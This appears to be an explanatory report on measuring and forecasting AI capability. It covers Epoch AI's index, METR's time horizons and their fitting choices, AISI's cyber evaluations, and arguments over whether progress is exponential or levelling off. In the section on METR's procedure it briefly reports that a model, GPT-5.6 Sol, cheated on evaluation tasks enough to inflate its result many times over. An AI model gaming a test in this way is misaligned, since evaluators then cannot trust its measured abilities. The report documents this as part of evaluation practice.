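| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
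| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

Each benchmark distinguishes between models over only part of the ability scale. GPT-4 scored near the maximum on GSM8K when it still scored very low on the competition papers. Because the ranges that different benchmarks cover overlap, the index can track progress from Llama 2 to GPT-5.

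According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, or about 16 points a year.

The values are uncertain and change between editions. OpenAI's o1 has an estimate of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Its successor o3 scored about 144 in an edition with 39 benchmarks and 147 in a later one, which halved its distance from GPT-5. Part of that change may come from Epoch AI now combining a model's best scores across its settings. An analyst should take the whole series from one edition, because a three-point change equals about two and a half months of progress.

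The index now includes METR's time horizons, so a close match between the two is weaker confirmation than it was in the original comparison, when the index did not include them.

### Elo ratings and principal components

Elo ratings, which come from chess, rank players by who beats whom. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the expected score of A is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives A an expected score of 64% against B, and a lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one. For AI models, the contest is usually a person's vote for the better of two answers to the same question. The Elo formula has the same form as an item response model in which every question has the same slope, with a task taking the place of the opponent. One logit equals about 174 Elo points.

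Elo ratings have no maximum, but they stop separating models when the judges can no longer tell which answer is better. Chess engines have a similar problem, as Gregory Lewis (2026) describes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The best engines almost always draw from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced ones. For dangerous skills, judges reach their limit much earlier, since few voters could tell a workable virology protocol from a flawed one.

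A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. To find the first one, the analyst puts the benchmark scores on a common scale, then finds the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this number captures most of the differences between them. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, of Epoch AI, in which the first component roughly matched their ability scale. A second component, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and maths.

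| Measure | What it needs | When it stops separating models |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of one suite | One suite, run the same way each time | When models fail only a few tasks, or pass only a few |
| Stitched ability | Many suites with models in common | When the best models saturate the hardest suites |
| Elo rating | Head-to-head contests or votes | When most contests are draws or judges cannot see a difference |
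| First principal component | A nearly complete table of scores | When most of the benchmarks saturate |

A principal component of raw pass rates has an upper limit, which a model reaches by scoring 100% on every benchmark. Stitched ability has no such limit, but analysts can measure it only while the best models still fail part of some benchmark.

### Does the scale have a real unit?

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that this follows from the formula and that no one has measured it. For example, the logistic function turns successive scores of 50%, 73% and 88% on one suite into two steps of one unit each, so progress looks steady, whereas a straight-line rule gives steps of 23 and 15 points, so progress appears to slow.

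The two rules fit the data almost equally well. When Ho and colleagues refitted all their scores with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the R² was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic function. Lewis adds that the logistic fit assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would establish only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that kept this order would fit equally well.

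Lewis also worries that benchmarks change along with the models they measure, because designers aim them at current models. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Many of the new ones also test the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could therefore come from changes in the tests. He says the evidence is far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the fit had handled the steeper benchmarks correctly.

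Even so, Lewis expects other plausible functions to change the details but leave the broad trend much the same. A forecaster also doesn't need a single correct unit for ability. Suppose three models released a year apart have abilities of 2.00, 2.55 and 3.10, and the target is 4.20. A straight line reaches the target two years after the last model. Someone who measured ability as e^C instead would get 7.4, 12.8 and 22.2 and would say that progress is accelerating, but an exponential curve fitted to those numbers reaches the target, now 66.7, on the same date.

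An analyst who changes the scale but keeps the same kind of curve can get a different forecast. A straight line through 7.4, 12.8 and 22.2 takes about six years to reach the target, but it fits the three models badly, so past data can help to choose between the forecasts. Anyone can therefore check the claim that frontier ability has risen in a straight line on this index, whereas whether AI is improving at a constant rate depends on the scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking the units first and following concrete milestones instead of a single number. An analyst who projects the index can similarly convert the result back into expected scores on particular tasks.

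### Scales for biology or cyber alone

A general index can suggest roughly what a new model will score on a dangerous capability suite, but Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may have low index values even though they are very capable in their field. Cybench and ExploitBench are only two of the index's 59 benchmarks, so a sudden gain in hacking might hardly change a model's index value. Ho and colleagues say that when a benchmark depends on particular skills, it may be better to extrapolate that benchmark's own scores.

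Epoch AI also publishes separate scales for maths, software engineering and cyber. The cyber scale uses many benchmarks that are not in the general index, and a model needs results on at least two of them. Epoch AI aligns each scale with the general one, so a cyber value of 160 means that a model's cyber results are what one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. If its general value is 155, its cyber skills are about four months ahead of its general ability at the current pace of progress. With only two results, though, an unusually large token budget on one of them could produce a lead of that size.

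Biology is harder because tests of hazardous knowledge also measure general scientific knowledge. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. The biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, fell on the same axis as general science questions and FrontierMath. On WMDP's biology part, the best model scored 87.5% and experts scored 60.5%. The lab concluded that scores on these tests depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do research. A scale built from them would therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can help someone carry out laboratory work.

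The same project shows how much data it takes to estimate several abilities. Only 6% of the cells in its table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and repeated fits at first gave different answers. The lab had to assume that more expert groups of people do at least as well as less expert ones, and that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

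A scale for one field has fewer parameters to estimate, but fewer scores are available. With 12 models and five suites, the stitching formula has 20 unknowns (12 abilities, five difficulties and five slopes, minus the two values that the anchor fixes). If only a fifth of the 60 possible scores were filled in, as in the general fit, there would be 12 scores for 20 unknowns. Evaluators would therefore have to run most of the models on most of the suites, under the same conditions, and include some suites that the best models still mostly fail. They would also need to publish the scores, and developers often withhold biology scores. Results on individual tasks would help most, because they would let analysts use item response theory directly.

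The capability threshold also needs a score on the ability scale. Suppose a developer sets it at an 80% pass rate on a suite with difficulty 2 and slope 2. The logit of 80% is 1.39, so the threshold is 2 + 1.39 ÷ 2 = 2.69. If the best model has an ability of 2.0 and ability in that field rises by 0.55 units a year, a model will reach the threshold in about 15 months.

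## Measuring ability by how long tasks take people

The ability scales in the previous section have no natural unit. METR's time horizon measures ability by the time a skilled person needs for a task. A horizon of two hours is easier to picture than 150 index points, and like the earlier scales, the time horizon has no upper limit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, classify the method as item response theory tied to an outside measure. They name the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading, as a forerunner.

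### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR (2026) introduced its Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January 2026, with 228 tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in two hours and in eight hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
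2. METR chooses a scaffold for the model on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model on every task in the suite six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. Staff review suspected cheating, which can change the result many times over, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.
4. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

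For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and an expert's value stands in for them.

The curve in step 4 is

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. The fit estimates two numbers for each model: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula in odds is simpler to work with:

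p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

When t equals h the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. METR chooses the h and β that maximise

ℓ = Σ w × [S × ln(p) + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

S is the model's success rate on a task. Apart from the weight w, this is the binomial likelihood used earlier for pass rates. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so w is 1 ÷ √(family size). A family of 16 related tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

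With only two groups of tasks, the fit is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a model passes 90% of 15-minute tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. The odds of success are 9 and 0.67, and their natural logarithms differ by 2.60. The task lengths differ by a factor of 32, whose natural logarithm is 3.47. So β is 2.60 ÷ 3.47 = 0.75, and the curve crosses 50% at about 4.7 hours.

The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually work several times faster than a person on the tasks they can complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who could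 retry without limit would therefore solve about two-thirds of such tasks.

### The 80% horizon

A user who needs more reliability than a coin toss can ask for the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1, so the formula becomes

4 = (h ÷ t)^β

Taking both sides to the power 1/β and solving for t gives

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the factor (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A model with the same 50% horizon but β = 1 would have an 80% horizon of three hours. The difference between the two runs through the whole range of lengths:

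| Task length | Success rate, β = 0.6 | Success rate, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 33% |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### The UK institute's cyber version

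AISI applies the same idea to its narrow cyber suite, the self-contained hacking tasks it runs under a fixed token cap. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest, which may be too high or too low. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon and so stays within the suite's range for longer as models improve. With a slope of 0.6, for example, a model whose 80% horizon is 1.2 hours has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite.

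Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Solving one more or one fewer changes the group's success rate by 17 points. AISI says that a larger sample might include long tasks that models find easier or harder than the current ones, which would shift the horizon up or down.

The measure leaves out much of what a real attack involves. The narrow tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker uses, and nobody defends the systems in them. AISI says its evidence does not show how the abilities would carry over to defended systems. The measure also excludes AISI's two mock networks, because two are too few to estimate a horizon from. A cyber horizon of two hours therefore describes isolated puzzles that take an expert two hours, not two hours of progress through a company's network.

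### METR's check of its own model

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting and published a check of its other choices. The mistake was a regularisation term (a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values) that penalised large values of β and so made every curve too shallow. Removing its effect cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

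METR then tried about ten other ways to relate success to task length, including curves with thicker tails, splines (smooth curves built from short pieces) and a rolling average. Across reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than the standard fit.

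Much of that difference comes from failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model succeeds 90% of the time, the task contributes −0.69 to the sum ℓ, compared with −0.33 if the curve had predicted 90%. Fitting the curve to these failures therefore makes it flatter. To test this effect, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

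METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the other families. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models gave the most accurate predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as the standard method does, seems to add more noise than information.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could train on them. When METR excluded these tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. One was a reinforcement learning task that Claude Opus 4.5 had never passed and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised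 the RE-Bench ones. These tasks are also optimisation problems, which Claude Opus 4.6 is good at in general. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the highest values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than labeled, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how far the horizon rose, and extrapolating that relationship back to zero noise. The method is very rough, since adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

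| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

METR says that reasonable choices generally give results within its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. At a doubling time of four months, the difference between the first and last rows of the table is a little under five months of progress.

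Some corrections raise the horizon. METR computes task lengths from successful human attempts only, although the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, about as much as METR's noise correction lowers them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis, so a forecaster can rely on the slope of the trend more than on any single horizon. However, the slope itself would be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

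### Why the edge of the suite is worse

Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model METR had measured by March 2026. Almost every change to the analysis affected it more than it affected other models, because a horizon near the end of the suite depends on the slope.

Suppose an analyst knows a model's success rate on two-hour tasks precisely and has to infer h, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Rearranging the odds formula gives h = t × odds^(1/β), with t = 2 hours.

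| Success on two-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 0.8 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h | 2 h | 1 |
| 60% | 3.3 h | 3.9 h | 1.2 |
| 80% | 11.3 h | 20 h | 1.8 |
| 90% | 31 h | 78 h | 2.5 |

If the model passes half of the two-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours whatever the slope. If it passes 90% of them, its horizon is much longer, and a modestly shallower slope lengthens it by days of working time. Longer tasks would show directly where the model starts to fail, but the METR suite has none over 30 hours. For weak models, a shallower slope shortens the horizon. A model that passes 20% of two-hour tasks has a horizon of 21 minutes with the steeper slope and 12 minutes with the shallower one. This is why the regularisation mistake raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, making the trend look too steep.

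AISI ran into the same limit. Its cyber suite had no tasks long enough to measure how sharply the strongest models' reliability would fall, so the upper bounds of those models' intervals became very large. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

### Few long tasks

METR accepts the most common complaint about time horizons, that the top of the scale is based on very little data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less and said that METR had to build much longer ones. Time Horizon 1.1 had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. As a result, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks.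 The other 26 lengths are estimates, which are noisier than timings.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

How long a task takes a person doesn't always match how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian tested how closely the two match, using METR's public results for 26 models. They kept the success curve but replaced ln t in its formula with a flexible function of task length, fitted to the data and the same for every model. Their fits predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

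Difficulty for models rises steadily with human time over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while the same tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. On METR's figures, GPT-4 started near the bottom of the flat stretch, at about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it, at an hour, so some of the growth in between was easier than it looks on the chart. A fit to horizons above 30 minutes only would be a useful check on projections for today's models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they find that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall. They cannot say whether the relationship stays regular beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

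METR agrees that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for what models find hard, and says that this and the choice of tasks are the largest sources of uncertainty. It also notes that its contractors know nothing about a project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who has worked on the code for years. Each task must be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. AISI argues that timing people is still more objective than the other ways of rating difficulty.

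### Which tasks go in

When METR moved from its first suite to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new horizons generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but they did not all move in the same direction:

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
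| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the first suite and 61 times on the second. METR attributes the changes between suites mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, with a small part due to new testing software. It considers the new suite better and worth a slight change in what the horizon measures, but concedes that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, so a long series of estimates has to mix the two suites.

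Testing a different kind of work can change the measured time horizon even more. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with the 12 hours METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

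Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. METR lends this some support by warning on its page that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messy ones. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI estimated its task lengths and success rates and chose the tasks from its own staff's work. The better guide for forecasting misuse is whichever set of tasks more closely resembles the harmful activity. Breaking into a system has a clear test of success, so it may resemble METR's tasks more than research work does.

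### Suites newer than Time Horizon 1.1

METR has started to measure more than the time horizon. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September 2026, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November with an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did less well on tasks that need judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced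 none that METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The UK institute's newest test is a harder network rather than a longer set of timed tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours. That is the model's own running time, so it is not a time horizon. The test had no human defenders, and a fault in the network's router gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended. An all-or-nothing result on one network also cannot show a rate of improvement. AISI would need many such networks, with human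 timings, to put them on the same scale as its narrow tasks.

### Why biology has no accepted equivalent

No time horizon for hazardous biology has gained general acceptance, perhaps because METR's method is hard to apply there. METR uses self-contained tasks with full instructions and a scoring program, and people attempt them under much the same conditions as the models. A program can check code in seconds, but finding out whether someone has grown a virus takes a laboratory and often days. A language model also cannot take the same laboratory test as a person unless someone carries out its instructions, and then the result depends partly on that person's skill.

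Time is also a worse measure of difficulty in biology. Biologists spend much of their week waiting for cells to grow, which makes an experiment longer but not harder. A task suite would have to count only hands-on work, much as METR excludes repetition. Evaluators would then have to time enough skilled people on each task, but the steps that matter most for making a weapon are dangerous, and few people are qualified to do them. Evaluators could hardly publish the tasks for others to check.

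Time horizons measured on software tasks can't substitute for horizons measured on biology tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Evaluators could build a partial biology horizon from tasks done entirely on a computer, such as analysing genetic sequences or planning an experiment. Programs could score some of these tasks, but experts would have to grade the plans. This horizon would still leave out laboratory work, where the trial of 153 people found no significant benefit from AI.

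## Deciding whether a trend is exponential or levelling off

METR's time horizon has no upper limit, so nothing in the measure shows whether it will keep doubling. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, which at least limits how high a plateau could be. If time horizons are levelling off, an analyst has to estimate the height of the plateau from the same few data points that show the trend.

### A sigmoid through METR's horizons

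Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 frontier models that METR had measured from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d the release date, σ the logistic function and γ the plateau. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR also tried a sigmoid in its original study but put the inflection point far in the future.

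Ge and colleagues then fitted a curve with two parts:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The first part, b, is the base model's ability, and r is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. When both are fitted as sigmoids, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines for the two parts, and compared all the fits by mean squared error. The last column below is the square root of that error, roughly how far a typical model lies from the curve.

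| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 min |
| Two parts, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 min |
| Two parts, both splines | 511.80 | 23 min |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 min |

*Position*, a version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The stated aim of both versions is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

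### Why staggered sigmoids can look exponential

The two-part curve assumes that each technology improves quickly and then reaches a limit, after which a newer one continues the progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of aircraft speed records. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each reached a limit, and nobody has paid for a successor to the ramjet, so the record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h.

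Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, the product of k sigmoids of equal steepness, with midpoints spaced α apart (α must be at least 2):

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Well before its midpoint, a sigmoid grows almost exactly like eˣ, and well after it, the sigmoid stays close to 1. In a product of k sigmoids, all k factors are growing before the first midpoint, so the product grows like e^(kx). Each time a factor flattens, the coefficient of x in the exponent drops by about one, and after the last midpoint the product is flat.

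The product of three sigmoids spaced 4 time units apart doubles every 0.28 time units at the first midpoint, every 0.46 at the second and every 1.34 at the third. Over a short stretch, this would look like exponential growth. On a logarithmic chart of the whole period, though, the curve's slope falls from the first midpoint on, long before the plateau. METR's time horizons instead grew faster, with doubling times shortening from about seven months to about four.

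A series of increasingly strong methods could still produce that pattern, so the theorem shows that a plateau could follow a long rise without showing that one is near. Ge and colleagues accept this and say the forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to experts in the field.

### What the errors measure

The low error of the single sigmoid is weaker evidence than it looks, mostly because of the scale used to measure it. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so the newest models count far more than the old ones. A refit of their sigmoid to METR's published horizons gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR had measured 5.4 minutes. That error is small in minutes,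 but it is a factor of nearly 20. The difference in scale probably also explains why METR's own sigmoid had a much later inflection point.

Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the error that the table reports. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in logarithms, and the two-part curves were fitted to maximise the probability of the results on individual tasks. The sigmoid also has three parameters while METR's exponential has two, and every error is measured on the same models used to set the parameters. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair.

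The exponential's large error mostly comes from progress that was faster than it predicted. A straight line through the logarithms of the 15 horizons reproduces METR's error almost exactly, and four models that did better than the line account for over 90% of it: o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* also reports that these models reached their horizons one to three months ahead of the seven-month trend.

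The apparent bend is also based on few tasks. The 2025 models had time horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of that length in METR's first suite.

### Testing the plateau on later models

A logistic curve is at half its maximum at its inflection point, so the inflection date determines the height of the fitted plateau. On that date, 6 June 2025, the frontier was between o3, at about 1.5 hours, and Grok 4, at about 1.8 hours. Half the plateau is therefore about 1.7 hours, and the full plateau is about 3.4 hours. A full refit gives the same height, with an error of 26 compared with the published 27.37.

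That lets us compare the curve with models it was not fitted to. The table adds two exponentials, one fitted to all 15 models and one to only the ten released from May 2024 onwards. All three projections were recalculated from METR's first-suite horizons.

| Model | Sigmoid | Exponential, all 15 models | Exponential, since May 2024 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.7 h | 2.2 h | 3.7 h | 4.8 h |
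| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.0 h | 2.8 h | 5.3 h | 12.0 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3.2 h | 3.5 h | 7.3 h | at least 16 h |

Every curve was too low, and the recent exponential was the closest each time. The sigmoid did slightly better than the seven-month exponential on the first two models, because its steep middle section tracked the fast progress of 2025. The two-part curve followed the seven-month exponential until July 2026, when it was still below five hours, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had passed in February.

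Some of the gap could be measurement error. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the same suite as the fitted data, but METR's intervals often extend a factor of two each way, so this model alone could not rule out a plateau of 3.4 hours. The other two estimates come from Time Horizon 1.1, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR's lowest reanalysis for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes. Dividing that by 1.55, to undo an increase as large as GPT-5's, gives 3.4 hours, so with both corrections this model's result would still be consistent with the plateau.

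Claude Mythos Preview's result is harder to explain away. Its interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the lower end is still about 5.5 hours after the same division. The suite cannot measure the model's horizon precisely, but the uncertainty is mostly about how far above 16 hours it is.

These results refute a plateau at 3.4 hours, but they provide little evidence for or against one at 50 or 500 hours, which the original data could not have excluded either. Refitting the sigmoid with a plateau fixed at 10 hours moves the inflection point to about June 2026 and raises the typical error from 5 minutes to 8, a trivial difference compared with the uncertainty in the horizons. Some reasons to expect a slowdown do not depend on any fitted curve, such as the slower growth in compute that Whitfill and colleagues modelled.

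Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, lists other cases where forecasters saw a levelling off too soon, including repeated projections that the growth of solar power was about to stall. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is then

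s ÷ (T + s)

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years and the chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. The result depends on which trend is used. The faster pace since 2024 is only about two years old, so the same rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within two more.

### The case for faster than exponential growth

Alexander also helped to write AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and that makes the opposite claim. One of its forecasting models projects METR's 80% horizon until AI can do the work of a company's best programmers, faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave 40 to 45% probability to growth that is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The time for n doublings is then

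t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Doublings | 80% horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| 40 | about 140 million working years | 180 months | 44.3 months |

The value of t stays below 45 months however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite in early 2029 if the count starts at publication. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a horizon that started at 15 nanoseconds would become infinite in the same month. He also fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's data. They were almost indistinguishable over the past data, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

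The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the models already are. They agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for their curve. Their main argument was conceptual. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. If such a system can exist with a finite amount of computing, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They added that planning and correcting mistakes are much the same skill in a one-year task as in a two-year task, so later doublings should need less new ability.

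The main question is whether that acceleration starts at horizons near today's, since decades of ordinary doubling could come before an infinite horizon. Titotal also doubts the argument about skills, because models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones. The authors' intuition was that substantial acceleration begins between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, but METR's suite has no tasks that long.

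Titotal also found that the model fitted the past badly. The forecasters traced this to a bug in how it handled AI's contribution to research. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median date for the superhuman programmer by nine months. With all the corrections that critics and the forecasters had found, one forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of reaching that milestone by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. After the bug fix, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better, but the forecasters put that partly down to luck, since they had not run the check before publishing. They now think they should have given acceleration more weight.

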